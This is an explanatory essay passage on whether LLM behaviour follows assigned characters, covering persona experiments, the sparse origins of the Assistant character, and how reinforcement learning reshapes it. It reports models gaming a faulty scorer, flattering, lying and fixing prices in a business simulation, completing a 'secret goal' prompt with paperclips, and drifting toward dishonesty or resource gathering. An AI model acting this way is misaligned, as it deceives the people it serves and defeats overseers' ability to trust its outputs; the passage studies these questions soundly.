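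The characters were clearly present. In interviews during the stories, their answers matched their profiles closely from beginning to end. This agrees with *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), in which a simple classifier identified which of 43 personas had produced a text 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. But at about three quarters of the 2,824 choices in the main analysis, the model's action without the profile was already one that the profile allowed. The profile demonstrably changed the level of force in only 7% to 18% of choices, depending on the model. The difference was largest where a character was supposed to act forcefully:

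| What the profile calls for | Character does it | Model does it without the profile | Character does something milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 86% | 80% | 3% |
| Oppose openly | 85% | 70% | 8% |
| Cross a line | 80% | 66% | 20% |

One character, Isolde, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint and confirms this in every interview. At a point that calls for force, she makes a more cautious choice, and so does the model when it isn't given her profile. This caution made the stories stall. Of the 40 original endings, 39 resolve the central conflict, but only 7 of the 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved.

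This is good evidence that an assigned character does not fully determine what a model does. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model, because the default behaviour may come from the Assistant persona, persisting while the model plays another character. Zhang and colleagues call it the post-trained assistant default. They did not test base models, so the experiment can't show how much of the caution comes from post-training. The reluctance to take irreversible steps recurs across stories, as a goal of the model's own would, but it does not amount to a goal because it favours no particular outcome.

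### An underspecified character

The Assistant started out with very little character. *Signifier flotation devices* (2025) traces modern chatbots back to a 2021 Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The Anthropic researchers turned a language model into an assistant by showing it fourteen sample conversations in which an AI behaves helpfully. Those conversations can establish that the Assistant is polite and informative, but not what it wants or whether it would mind being shut down.

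*the void*, an influential essay by nostalgebraist (2025), is about this gap. It argues that developers started with a highly underspecified assistant character, and that models fill in the rest partly from what people write about language models. In Bayesian terms, many characters fit the sample conversations equally well, so which one the model adopts depends on the text it learned from.

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what makes it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the standard example of a misaligned goal in stories about AI takeover. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The result suggests that the model takes a goal from such stories when the text requires one. It is not evidence that the model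 had been hiding a goal, because the opening words already presupposed one.

The alignment researcher evhub agreed with nearly all of nostalgebraist's essay but doubted that writing about future alignment problems has a substantial effect on models. In a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, increasing the share of text about badly behaved AI in prediction training made the finished assistant behave worse, and increasing the share about well-behaved AI made it behave better. These results support nostalgebraist on the direction of the effect, but not necessarily on its size when such text appears in its natural proportions.

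Developers can also try to fill the gap deliberately. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduces the desired character during prediction training instead of leaving it to post-training. According to the paper, post-training controls which persona the Assistant becomes but can't install values the model hasn't already learned. However, further training could easily weaken the character.

### What reinforcement learning adds

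*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes a hypothetical base model with three personas, the rude Larry and the more helpful Bob and Alice. Supervised training on examples of good replies makes Larry less likely to speak. According to the post, it is tempting to think that reinforcement learning also just selects between personas.

The two methods differ in what they ask for. Supervised training supplies text to match, so there is still a source to predict. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own attempts and strengthens those that score well, much as the card player learned to open with diamonds by training on its own wins. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of a reply y and r(y) its reward. Developers often add a penalty of weight β for departing from the base model, and training then maximizes

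Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / p(y) ) ].

By the same reasoning as for Shannon's generator, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ p(y) exp( r(y) / β ).

Suppose the base model gives one of three kinds of reply, and the third kind earns a high score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | Weak training (β = 1) | Strong training (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 90% | 74% | 0.01% |
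| Flattering | 2 | 9.9% | 22% | 0.06% |
| Exploits the scoring | 5 | 0.1% | 4% | 99.93% |

Weak training changes the relative odds of things the base model was already likely to do. With strong training, the policy depends almost entirely on the reward, and its shortest description becomes "get a high score".

Goal-seeking in an agent trained heavily with reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence about pure predictors. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to run a business for maximum profit, and it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The instructions supplied the goal, and post-training had shaped how the model pursues goals, so the result doesn't show that predicting text produces a drive for profit. The coin flip is more informative because it includes a comparison with the base model, which had the same prediction training but showed almost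 no preference. The preference therefore seems to have arisen during post-training.

It is uncertain how much reinforcement learning creates from scratch. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that later training mostly brings out existing abilities. They also cite a study in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to acquire abilities their base models lacked.

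Some evidence suggests that certain kinds of reinforcement learning weaken assigned characters. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) studied models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. This training made performance less sensitive to the assigned persona, but it also made the portrayal less faithful, for instance when a model had to solve math problems as a kindergartener would. Part of this evidence comes from comparing different families of models, which also differ in many other ways.

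### Whether the character survives

In 2026 a dispute developed over whether the character account will still hold as models receive more reinforcement learning. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that the persona selection model is roughly true today but argues that it will fail, because the training text contains no real superintelligence for a language model to imitate. If reinforcement learning makes Claude vastly more capable, the language model will have to extrapolate how such a Claude would behave, and the result may differ from what people would come to value if they grew wiser.

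The post also points out that much of a model's reasoning has little to do with character. A model can propose several answers, compare them and pick the best, and reinforcement learning improves each of these steps. Character affects which answers the model proposes and which it rejects. A friendly robot fetching coffee doesn't consider kicking a baby out of its way, or rejects the plan if it does. Training that rewards only fetching the coffee does nothing to preserve that restraint.

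One reply was that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superintelligent role model either, so the argument applies to most routes to superintelligence. Another was that capabilities grow gradually, so traits strengthened throughout post-training should mostly persist, and the model's character never has to be settled from scratch. The second reply is persuasive if later training keeps rewarding those traits, but less so if training on difficult tasks rewards behaviour that conflicts with them, as in the scoring example.

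Others think the change has already begun. One critic noted that the exact wording of a prompt matters far less than it used to, and took this as a sign that models are moving away from the text they first learned from. A defender of the character account drew the opposite conclusion, since a person would also understand a loosely worded request. Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that the account did not become a worse guide to AI behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also find it plausible that the account will become much less useful. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the work, lists this among the points on which the company is less confident.

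A third possibility is that reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant, rather than replacing it or leaving it intact. A model trained to be honest might first learn that a convenient phrase doesn't count as a lie, and later that finishing the task matters more than honesty. Habits such as gathering resources could begin as ways of helping the user and continue after the model has stopped computing why they help. The result would develop from the Assistant but wouldn't resemble any character in the training text. The distinction between the character's goals and the model's would then be much less useful, because knowledge of human characters would no longer help predict the system's behavior.
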